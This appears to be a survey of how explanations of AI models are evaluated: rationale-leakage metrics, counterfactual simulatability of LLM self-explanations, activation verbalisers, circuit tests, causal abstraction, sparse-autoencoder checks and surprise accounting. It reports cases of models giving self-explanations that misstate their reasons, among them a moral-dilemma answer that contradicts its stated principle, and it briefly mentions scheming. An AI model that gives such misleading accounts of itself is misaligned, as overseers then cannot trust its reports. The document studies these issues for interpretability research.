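The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation lists relevant facts, such as that he is a person and that people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues made three leaky explanations for each question: the facts followed by the answer, a sentence joining the question and answer, and the answer alone. A good measure should give the first about the same score as the facts alone and the other two much lower scores.

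| Explanation | RORA | RORA without the three stages | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Facts and answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| Question and answer joined | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | Undefined |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. RORA is the only measure that puts the rows in the right order. REV ranks the bare answer first and the facts last. LAS scores the joined sentence above the facts. It has no value in two rows because T5 classed every explanation in those rows as leaking.

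RORA also agreed with human ratings better than REV did. Crowd workers rated explanations by four language models for 229 questions, and RORA ranked the models in the same order as the workers did. For individual explanations, the correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation is still modest, so it is better suited to comparing models than to judging a single explanation.

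The second row of the table matters most for good explanations that mention the answer. RORA doesn't penalise facts for appearing next to the answer, but the answer is often part of the reasoning, as in "Mushrooms last longest somewhere cold, and the refrigerator is the only cold place on the list." The second stage might replace "refrigerator" with each of the other options, and the evaluator would learn to ignore whichever place the explanation named. The explanation would then get credit for mentioning the cold but not for saying which place is cold, though the argument needs both.

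How much credit a restatement loses depends on the settings. A stronger penalty narrows the gap between the scores for the facts with and without the answer. But when Jiang and colleagues made the penalty very strong, the evaluator also stopped giving credit for useful content, and all the scores fell towards zero. On everyday multiple-choice questions, the sentence joining the question and answer still scored 0.33, a quarter of the score for human explanations (1.30), while the bare answer scored only 0.03.

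RORA, like REV, measures whether an explanation gives good grounds for an answer, not whether it describes why the model gave that answer. If a loan model based a decision on an applicant's age but produced a sensible explanation about income and debt, both measures could give that explanation a high score. LAS comes closer to testing whether an explanation reflects the model's reasons, because its observer predicts the model's own answers, but the explanation can still simply state the answer to be predicted.

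### Why new inputs defeat a simple restatement

In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original answer from the start, so an explanation that only repeats it adds no information. The observer must then predict the model's answer to a different input, for which the original answer may be wrong.

Suppose the observer has the loan applicant's file and knows that the model denied her. The table changes one of her five values at a time:

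| Change | Model's decision | Prediction from "the output was deny" | Prediction from "low income and high debt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| Lower debt | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| A previous default | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Over 30 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Lives in a city | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Without an explanation, an observer might guess that the model will give the same answer each time, and she would be right in three of the five cases. Neither the restatement nor the five-value list gives her a reason to change any of those guesses. If she is given "low income and high debt" and assumes that only those values mattered, she gets all five right. The test therefore rules out both kinds of worthless explanation.

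*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this comparison into a score called *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. In the loan example, "low income and high debt" scores (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 1, and the restatement and the list both score 0. An explanation that misleads the observer gets a negative score.

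An explanation that only lists the model's decisions on all five changed applications would score 1 on this test, even though it restates answers and gives no reasons for them. Evaluators can make such a list impractical by choosing the new inputs from a very large set and hiding them from whoever writes the explanation.

A correct explanation can also lower the observer's accuracy. The applicant with a low income, high debt and a previous default would still be denied if any one of these values changed, so an observer who always predicts the same decision is right every time. The default is a minimal sufficient reason for the denial, but an observer who is told this reason may predict that the model would have approved the applicant without the default. That prediction is wrong because the model would still deny her by another route. The test therefore penalises the explanation for what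 it suggests about that route, as well as for what it states.

The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of new inputs. An example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early use of this test on language models, shows how that choice can go wrong. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The new question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which a good explanation of the first answer would not need to include. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids such cases by taking both inputs from the same set of real records and allowing at most two features to differ.

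### Language models' explanations of their own answers

That paper tested 18 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes/no questions about short descriptions of people or situations, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers on 7,000 pairs of original and changed descriptions.

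Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Merely restating the answer could not have produced these gains, because the observers without explanations had also seen the original answers.

The gains do not show that the models were reporting their real reasons, because any sensible account of the case might help an observer. The researchers checked this by swapping each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer:

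| Models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, which the paper takes as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for the answer, and only a small part from anything specific to the model that answered.

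About 15% of the smallest model's explanations misled every observer, as did 6% to 9% of those from the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Explanations were least helpful on moral dilemmas like this one, with an NSG of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

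Such explanations have helped people less than they have helped language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, changed StrategyQA questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key word or adding background facts. With explanations, a weaker language model acting as observer became about 30 percentage points more accurate, and a stronger one about 15. The accuracy of 28 human participants rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

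The language model that stood in for people matched their individual predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Large gains for language models in this role are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people. People themselves gained six points on questions with added background facts, but almost nothing on questions that language models had rewritten freely.

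Hong and Roth also measured how often the language-model observers repeated the original answer. Explanations usually made them do this less often. The rate fell most, by 20 to 30 points, when the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question. A restatement probably wouldn't have this effect, because it only draws attention to the original answer again.

Results are less encouraging when the model's output is more than a yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. They suggest that the test may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. The hummingbird example is consistent with this,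 since the observer there failed because they lacked knowledge.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations by two ordinary models, one small and one large, did not help any of five observers, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, many of them wrong.

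This is consistent with the gains on medical and employment records. A record lists a few features, so a model's explanation can identify which ones mattered. Open-ended prompts come with no such list, and the behaviour that most needs explaining is behaviour that other models would not predict. If most of the benefit on records comes from reasons that any capable model would generate, that benefit should shrink when the behaviour is unusual. Restatements such as "The model refused because it declines such requests" are likely in these cases, when no better reason is available to the model or the observer.

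### Putting internal activations into words

Some researchers try to avoid relying on a language model's account of itself by reading its *activations*, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A *verbaliser* is a second language model, often a copy of the first, that receives these activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

A verbaliser can also restate, but it repeats the input instead of the answer. Suppose a model refuses a request about explosives, and the verbaliser describes the model's activations as "the user is asking about explosives". The description is correct, but a researcher could have read the same thing in the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether verbalisers ever supply more than this. They call information about a model *privileged*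 if someone can get it by inspecting the internals but not by using the model normally.

They studied two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts an activation from the first model into the verbaliser while the verbaliser reads a prompt, and needs no extra training when the two models are the same. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had tested both methods by checking whether the verbaliser could complete facts, such as naming the currency of a country that the first model had just read about.

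Li and colleagues' first check was to give the verbaliser the original text in place of the activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method did better than simply showing the verbaliser the text. For example, the words "United States" would have been enough for it to name the country's currency equally well. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has found anything inside the model.

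This leaves open how a verbaliser that sees only activations could use the text. To test whether the text can be recovered, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct passages from the activations. They then gave Llama 3 the reconstructed text and asked the same questions. Llama 3 averaged 64%, the same as LIT. So the activations contain enough of the input for a verbaliser to recover the text and answer from its own general knowledge, though this result doesn't show that verbalisers actually work this way.

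A fairer test needs facts that the first model knows and the verbaliser doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the first model on their biographies. They made three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the person's name, so a reader could often guess them. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were made up. The table shows how often each method gave the right country when the first model was a version of Llama 3:

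| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first version alone, LIT seems to extract the first model's knowledge very well, but its score drops sharply once a name no longer indicates a country. When given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbaliser produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, because it was predicting attributes from the names.

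The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. The made-up attributes were new to the verbaliser, so it might have failed to name them even if it had detected something in the activations. The shuffled version is better evidence because its attributes are ordinary words that the verbaliser has encountered before.

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, training the verbaliser but not the first model on facts about the made-up people. A verbaliser that only reported information from the first model should have got nothing right. LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, since the larger set of people used in training had at most ten possible values for each attribute. Even so, a verbaliser that names a favourite food for someone absent from the first model's training is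 not describing that model.

These results cover two methods and models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the tests asked about facts, and a verbaliser might do better at describing a plan or a reason for refusing. Li and colleagues still regard verbalisation as promising and suggest testing it on inputs to which the two models respond differently. If the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the first model's activations, that would suggest it is using information it could not have got from the text.

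## Testing accounts of a network's internals against trivial ones

Researchers can explain a behaviour by identifying the parts of the network that produce it, or the algorithm those parts carry out, rather than by describing the network's activations in words. They can test such accounts by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. But on each of the usual tests, some account that explains nothing gets the best score, unless researchers also limit how much an account may include or how freely they may interpret the network.

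### The whole network as a circuit

A *circuit* is the part of a network that a researcher holds responsible for a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, she switches off everything outside it and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. The whole network passes this test perfectly, because there is nothing outside it to switch off. Naming the whole network as the circuit for refusals is like explaining a loan denial with the five-value list, because both include what doesn't matter along with what does.

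Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called *indirect object identification*. Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one word to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and *name mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output.

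They measured how strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Call this score F. The whole network scored 3.56. To switch off a head, they replaced its activations with their average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They then tested their circuit in three ways:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone should score about the same as the whole network.
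- *Completeness*: the two scores should stay close when the same heads are off in both, whichever of the circuit's heads those are.
- *Minimality*: every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least when certain other heads are off.

The whole network gets a perfect result on faithfulness and completeness, because both tests then compare it with itself. Only minimality can exclude it. For each head v in a circuit C, the researchers look for a set K of other heads that makes

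|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

large. A head fails if no choice of K does this, so the whole network fails if it contains even one such head.

The set K is necessary because networks have backup components. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A test that removed one head at a time could therefore miss heads that the model normally uses. If either of two grounds is enough to deny an applicant, a minimal sufficient reason gives only one, but completeness and minimality together favour a circuit that includes both.

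The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the network's score. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, came even closer to the full score, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured a less complete account. Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. Some heads changed the score by only about 1% of the network's total, and the researchers could choose which other heads to remove before testing each one. The circuit did not fully pass the completeness test. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's score and the network's up to 3.09 apart.

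Later tests suggest that published circuits often contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the *edges*, or connections between parts, hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour but not how they produce it. Calling a head a "name mover" could also explain nothing, as can happen with "refusal direction". Wang and colleagues therefore calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

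Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave Mary the drink, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. As they acknowledge, someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the explanation that "the whole network does it" would not have suggested it.

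### Scoring circuits of every size

Wang and colleagues had to choose the sets of heads for their minimality test partly by hand. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that doesn't need this step. It scores circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits, and each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them.

For each circuit C in a network N, the benchmark calculates

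faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another and ∅ is the network with everything switched off. A circuit that does no better than ∅ scores 0, and one that matches the network scores 1. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between a graph of faithfulness against circuit size and a horizontal line at 1. Lower distances are better.

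A method that can only name the whole network must return an empty circuit at the nine smaller sizes, so its faithfulness is 0 at those sizes and 1 at the last. Its distance is about 0.75. Mueller and colleagues also scored circuits made of randomly chosen edges, which got 0.75 too on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Naming the whole network therefore does no better than chance on this task, even though it gets the top score on the simple faithfulness test. The best methods got 0.02 or 0.03.

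The comparison with random circuits can also expose weak methods. One method includes an edge if the output of one part closely resembles the input of the next. On the same task in Llama 3.1, it scored 0.83, worse than the 0.74 for random edges.

The benchmark is much less sensitive to moderate amounts of excess detail, because circuits with less than 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of the graph's width. A method that needed 5% of the edges to match the network would score about 0.03, and one that needed only 1% would score about 0.01, although its circuit would be a fifth of the size. Mueller and colleagues say their measure of minimality is useful mainly for comparing methods.

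*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition based on the benchmark got better scores by combining methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. But the benchmark's circuit scores still concern only where a behaviour comes from. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that working out what a circuit's parts do still mostly requires people, and that hardly any benchmarks test this step.

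### The hypothesis that everything matters

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests claims about what the parts of a network represent. It treats a hypothesis as a list of the activations that a researcher could replace with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher makes these replacements and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

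Suppose the loan model is a neural network, and an engineer thinks one of its components represents only whether the applicant has high debt. She can test this by replacing the component's activation for one applicant with its activation for another whose debt is equally high, whatever their income or age. If this changes the model's decisions, the component must represent something else as well.

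Suppose she instead claims that the component represents all five inputs and that every difference between applicants matters. She can then replace an activation only with one from an applicant with the same five values, so the activation never changes. The model's behaviour doesn't change either, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

Causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis wrongly treats something as irrelevant, but it doesn't penalise one for treating too much as relevant. Someone could therefore keep improving a hypothesis's score by withdrawing claims that things are irrelevant.

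She can avoid this by also reporting how many replacements each hypothesis allows. For an applicant with high debt, the hypothesis that only debt matters allows replacements from any of the 16 possible applicants with high debt, while the hypothesis that everything matters allows only one. If the model's decisions stay the same under both hypotheses, the one about debt is better because it makes a stronger claim. Like coverage, the count alone would favour the hypothesis that nothing matters, which allows replacements from all 32 possible applicants, so the engineer needs both the count and the test of behaviour.

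### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* goes further by matching a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, it carries 0. Setting the carry to 0 for 17 + 25 changes the result to 32.

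A researcher can try the same thing with a language model. She picks the activations that she thinks represent the carry, then runs the model on 17 + 25 with those activations replaced by their values from 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, her hypothesis has passed one trial. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

A network may spread the carry over many neurons instead of storing it in one, so the researcher uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into another list of the same length. She swaps some entries in the new list and then reverses the map. Most researchers have used linear maps, which in this setting can only rotate or reflect the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

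Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an infinite one, as pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
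4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

This is possible, roughly, because every input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from them. It can then arrange the new list so that, after any swap, reversing the map gives activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, whether or not the network does anything similar. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular cases without capturing a general pattern.

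The result resembles the 1961 theorem about scientific explanation, in which a logical trick lets almost any law explain almost any fact. If every algorithm for addition matches the network, then a reader who is told that the network matches the carry-the-one algorithm learns only that the network can add. The claim appears to describe the network's internals but trivially restates its behaviour.

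Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a computer could find such maps. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. They used Pythia networks with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones had learned the task. The non-linear maps still matched the algorithm to networks of every size, and the match was perfect for untrained networks with random parameters. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task.

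The largest network began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated map matched the network to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the network had finished training.

In a simpler network, conclusions about where the network stored information depended on the type of map. The network received two pairs of items and had to say whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps matched the network to the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps did almost perfectly in all three. One other algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, matched in only about half the trials with any of the maps, even though the theorem guarantees that a match exists. Sutter and colleagues think this was because their non-linear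 maps were too small.

### Ways to restrict the matching

If the map must be linear, a claimed match can be false. Mueller and colleagues tried to locate the carry in two language models with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a linear map. In the best layer, the answers matched in 65% of trials for Llama 3.1 and 35% for Gemma 2. When they looked for the answer to a multiple-choice science question, the best figures were 99% and 94%.

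But a low figure could mean either that the model doesn't carry the one or that it stores the carry in a way a linear map can't extract. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. The dilemma in their title is that a strict map may miss the real algorithm, while a flexible one may match an algorithm the network doesn't use. They also found that linear maps sometimes got more answers right than the network did on its own, so even a linear map may add something the network lacks.

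Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with other names. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a similar check. Its private test for this task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

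This safeguard doesn't require assuming beforehand how the network stores information. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a test that changed the sentences but kept the names would have missed the problem.

Researchers could also penalise complicated maps. The same issue arose in an earlier debate about *probes*, small models that read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information. Researchers proposed limiting how powerful probes could be, measuring their complexity, or checking how well they could memorise arbitrary labels. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

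### What random networks can rule out

Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks suggest testing any method on a network with random parameters too. If it does equally well there, its results on the trained network aren't evidence that the network has learned anything.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to *sparse autoencoders* in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These are small networks that break another network's activations down into a few patterns from a large collection. Each pattern has a *latent*, a number that shows how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers usually have language models write and test descriptions of latents, as they do for neurons.

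Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters with several random versions, and with a control in which the same word produced new random numbers every time it appeared. For the largest networks, descriptions of latents scored about as well in the random versions as in the trained one, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest networks, the random versions did noticeably worse.

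The descriptions of the random networks could still be correct. A random network treats each word consistently, so a latent can respond to a single word, and "the word 'bank'" may describe it perfectly. But the description only gives information about the text, not about what the network learned, much like the output of a verbaliser that only repeats the prompt.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as they would if they represented more abstract ideas. In random networks, they still responded to only one or a few words. The measure is only a rough sign of abstraction, since a latent that responded to an arbitrary mixture of words would also score high.

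Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, the patterns were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, they started out random and could change only a little. In a third, the part that determines when each latent is active stayed random. These are typical scores on four standard tests, where higher is better:

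| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding latents for known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful patterns. The evidence is weaker for the version whose patterns could change a little, because each pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves room for real learning.

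Their experiment with artificial data avoids this difficulty because they knew the correct patterns. They mixed 3,200 patterns, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

Comparing a trained network with a random one is a good way to expose descriptions that succeed trivially. "Whatever activates this latent" would be a perfect description in either network, so it would score zero if researchers counted only the difference between the two. The same is true of a complete log of a latent's activity. But a description that combines something the network learned with irrelevant detail can still score higher in the trained network. Equal scores also don't prove that the trained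 network's latents are meaningless, since the test may be too easy. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

### Charging for every bit

Another way to exclude worthless accounts is to add the information an account contains to the information it leaves unexplained. Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes/no outputs that look as unpredictable as fair coin tosses. Recording them directly takes 1,000 *bits*, where one bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. An account of these outputs is useful only if the total is less than 1,000 bits.

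| Account of the outputs | Bits in the account | Bits needed to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The outputs are what they are" | About 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A table of all the outputs | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A rule with 5 errors | 60 | 43 | 103 |
| The same rule with an irrelevant 20-bit condition | 80 | 43 | 123 |

The correction for the rule has to identify the five errors. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 cases out of 1,000, and picking out one of them takes about 43 bits. (Stating how many errors there are would take at most another 10.)

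Neither the restatement nor the table saves any bits, though they fail for opposite reasons. Irrelevant detail also raises the total, and so can an exception for a single case. Adding "except in case 617" to the rule would take about 10 bits, because there are 1,000 cases to choose from, and correcting the other four errors would still take 35, so the total would rise from 103 to 105. A 20-bit condition that fixed four errors at once would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the total to about 90.

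A rule may predict a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a measure for explanations of the mechanism, called total surprise. It is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise of the fact being explained, given the explanation. The first term measures how many things in the explanation just happened to work out.

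ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight yes/no inputs. Its two halves contain AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines them. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each row of the table adds one observation to the explanation above it:

| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
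| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half has an OR gate in the same place in the other half, and vice versa | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps on its own, but together with the last observation it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the OR gate does too.

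"The circuit always outputs TRUE" describes all 256 outputs and is far shorter than this explanation, so it would be preferred if explanations were judged only by length. Penalizing length excludes restatements when the outputs look random, as in the example with 1,000 outputs, but not when they follow a simple pattern. ARC's method excludes them in both cases. The sentence about the circuit describes 256 results that would each have had an even chance of being different, and it explains none of them. ARC's method would therefore give it a score of 256 bits, the same as no explanation at all.

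ARC allows some lookup tables as explanations. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total than a list of those facts, and ARC then considers the list good enough.

### The choice of language

The number of bits an account takes depends on the language it is written in. Listing the loan model's decisions on the 32 possible applicants takes 32 bits. Suppose a language can express only rules of the form "A and B, or C", where each letter stands for a different one of the five inputs. There are 30 such rules, so specifying "low income and high debt, or previous default" takes about 5 bits. In a language that gives every possible rule a name of equal length, the same rule takes 32 bits, as many as the list of decisions, because there are 2³² ways to assign approvals and denials to the applicants.

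A language could also contain the word "unqualified", defined as applying to everyone the model denies. "It denies the unqualified" would then be the shortest account. The obvious remedy is to count the length of definitions too. Defining the word by listing every decision takes 32 bits, so using the short sentence doesn't make the full explanation any shorter. If the definition uses the rule instead, the explanation is at least as long as the rule.

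A translator can define any words that the new language lacks, so translating an account into another language lengthens it by at most the length of those definitions. That added length could exceed the whole saving for the 32 loan decisions, but the choice between two ordinary languages would hardly matter with a million decisions.

ARC's figures depend on a similar choice. The observation about the final gate adds only one bit to the total because ARC assumes that the gate could only have been AND or OR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all were equally likely, the observation would add four bits. The restatement and the table in ARC's example would still be worse explanations, but the difference could change the order of two explanations with similar totals.

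An account with a low total can also leave out the cases that matter most. The 60-bit rule in the earlier example has the lowest total, but it doesn't explain any of the five errors. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, one commenter raises this problem for dangerous behaviour. An explanation would have to cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, even if scheming had no effect on the model's performance and explaining it didn't make the overall account simpler. It would also have to avoid using bits on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

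### Short proofs and explanatory virtues

An account of how a network works can also be used to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest number from a list. They then wrote several proofs, each establishing a minimum for a network's accuracy. A better understanding of the network should allow a proof of a higher minimum, or a shorter proof of the same one.

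ARC points out that both kinds of worthless account have counterparts among proofs about a network's accuracy: a proof that checks every input, which gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long, and a proof that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is very short but gives no information about the network. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of how the networks worked to write proofs between these extremes. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs, and that a more faithful account of it allows a higher guaranteed accuracy.

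The method has worked only on very simple networks so far, and the proofs revealed nothing new about them. A proof has to allow for every way small, patternless errors might combine, so the guaranteed accuracy drops as the proof gets shorter. ARC thinks proofs about large networks are unrealistic for this reason. It prefers estimates that assume there is no further structure until someone points some out. These estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven figures for the same kind of network.

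Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes a more recent target for this work. A method should predict features of a network's outputs at least as accurately as someone could by running the network on a sample of inputs. This standard is demanding because sampling requires no understanding of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judge methods like these by *explanatory virtues*, including accuracy, precision and simplicity. They rate compact proofs highly because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and precise explanations make it possible to prove more. Proving anything useful also generally requires an account of the network's causal mechanism.

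Trivial explanations can easily pass a test of a single virtue. "The network performs well because it is good at the task" is accurate and simple, and a table of every output is accurate and precise. Requiring a reasonable amount of each virtue would exclude both, because the first is not precise and the second is not simple.

Ranking the accounts that remain is harder, because someone has to decide how much simplicity to give up for more accuracy. Adding up bits settles this by giving a bit of explanation the same weight as a bit of error, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants a summary of the loan model. But an engineer looking for a rare and dangerous fault might prefer a 200-bit account with no errors to the 60-bit rule with five errors, even though the 200-bit account's total is almost twice as high.
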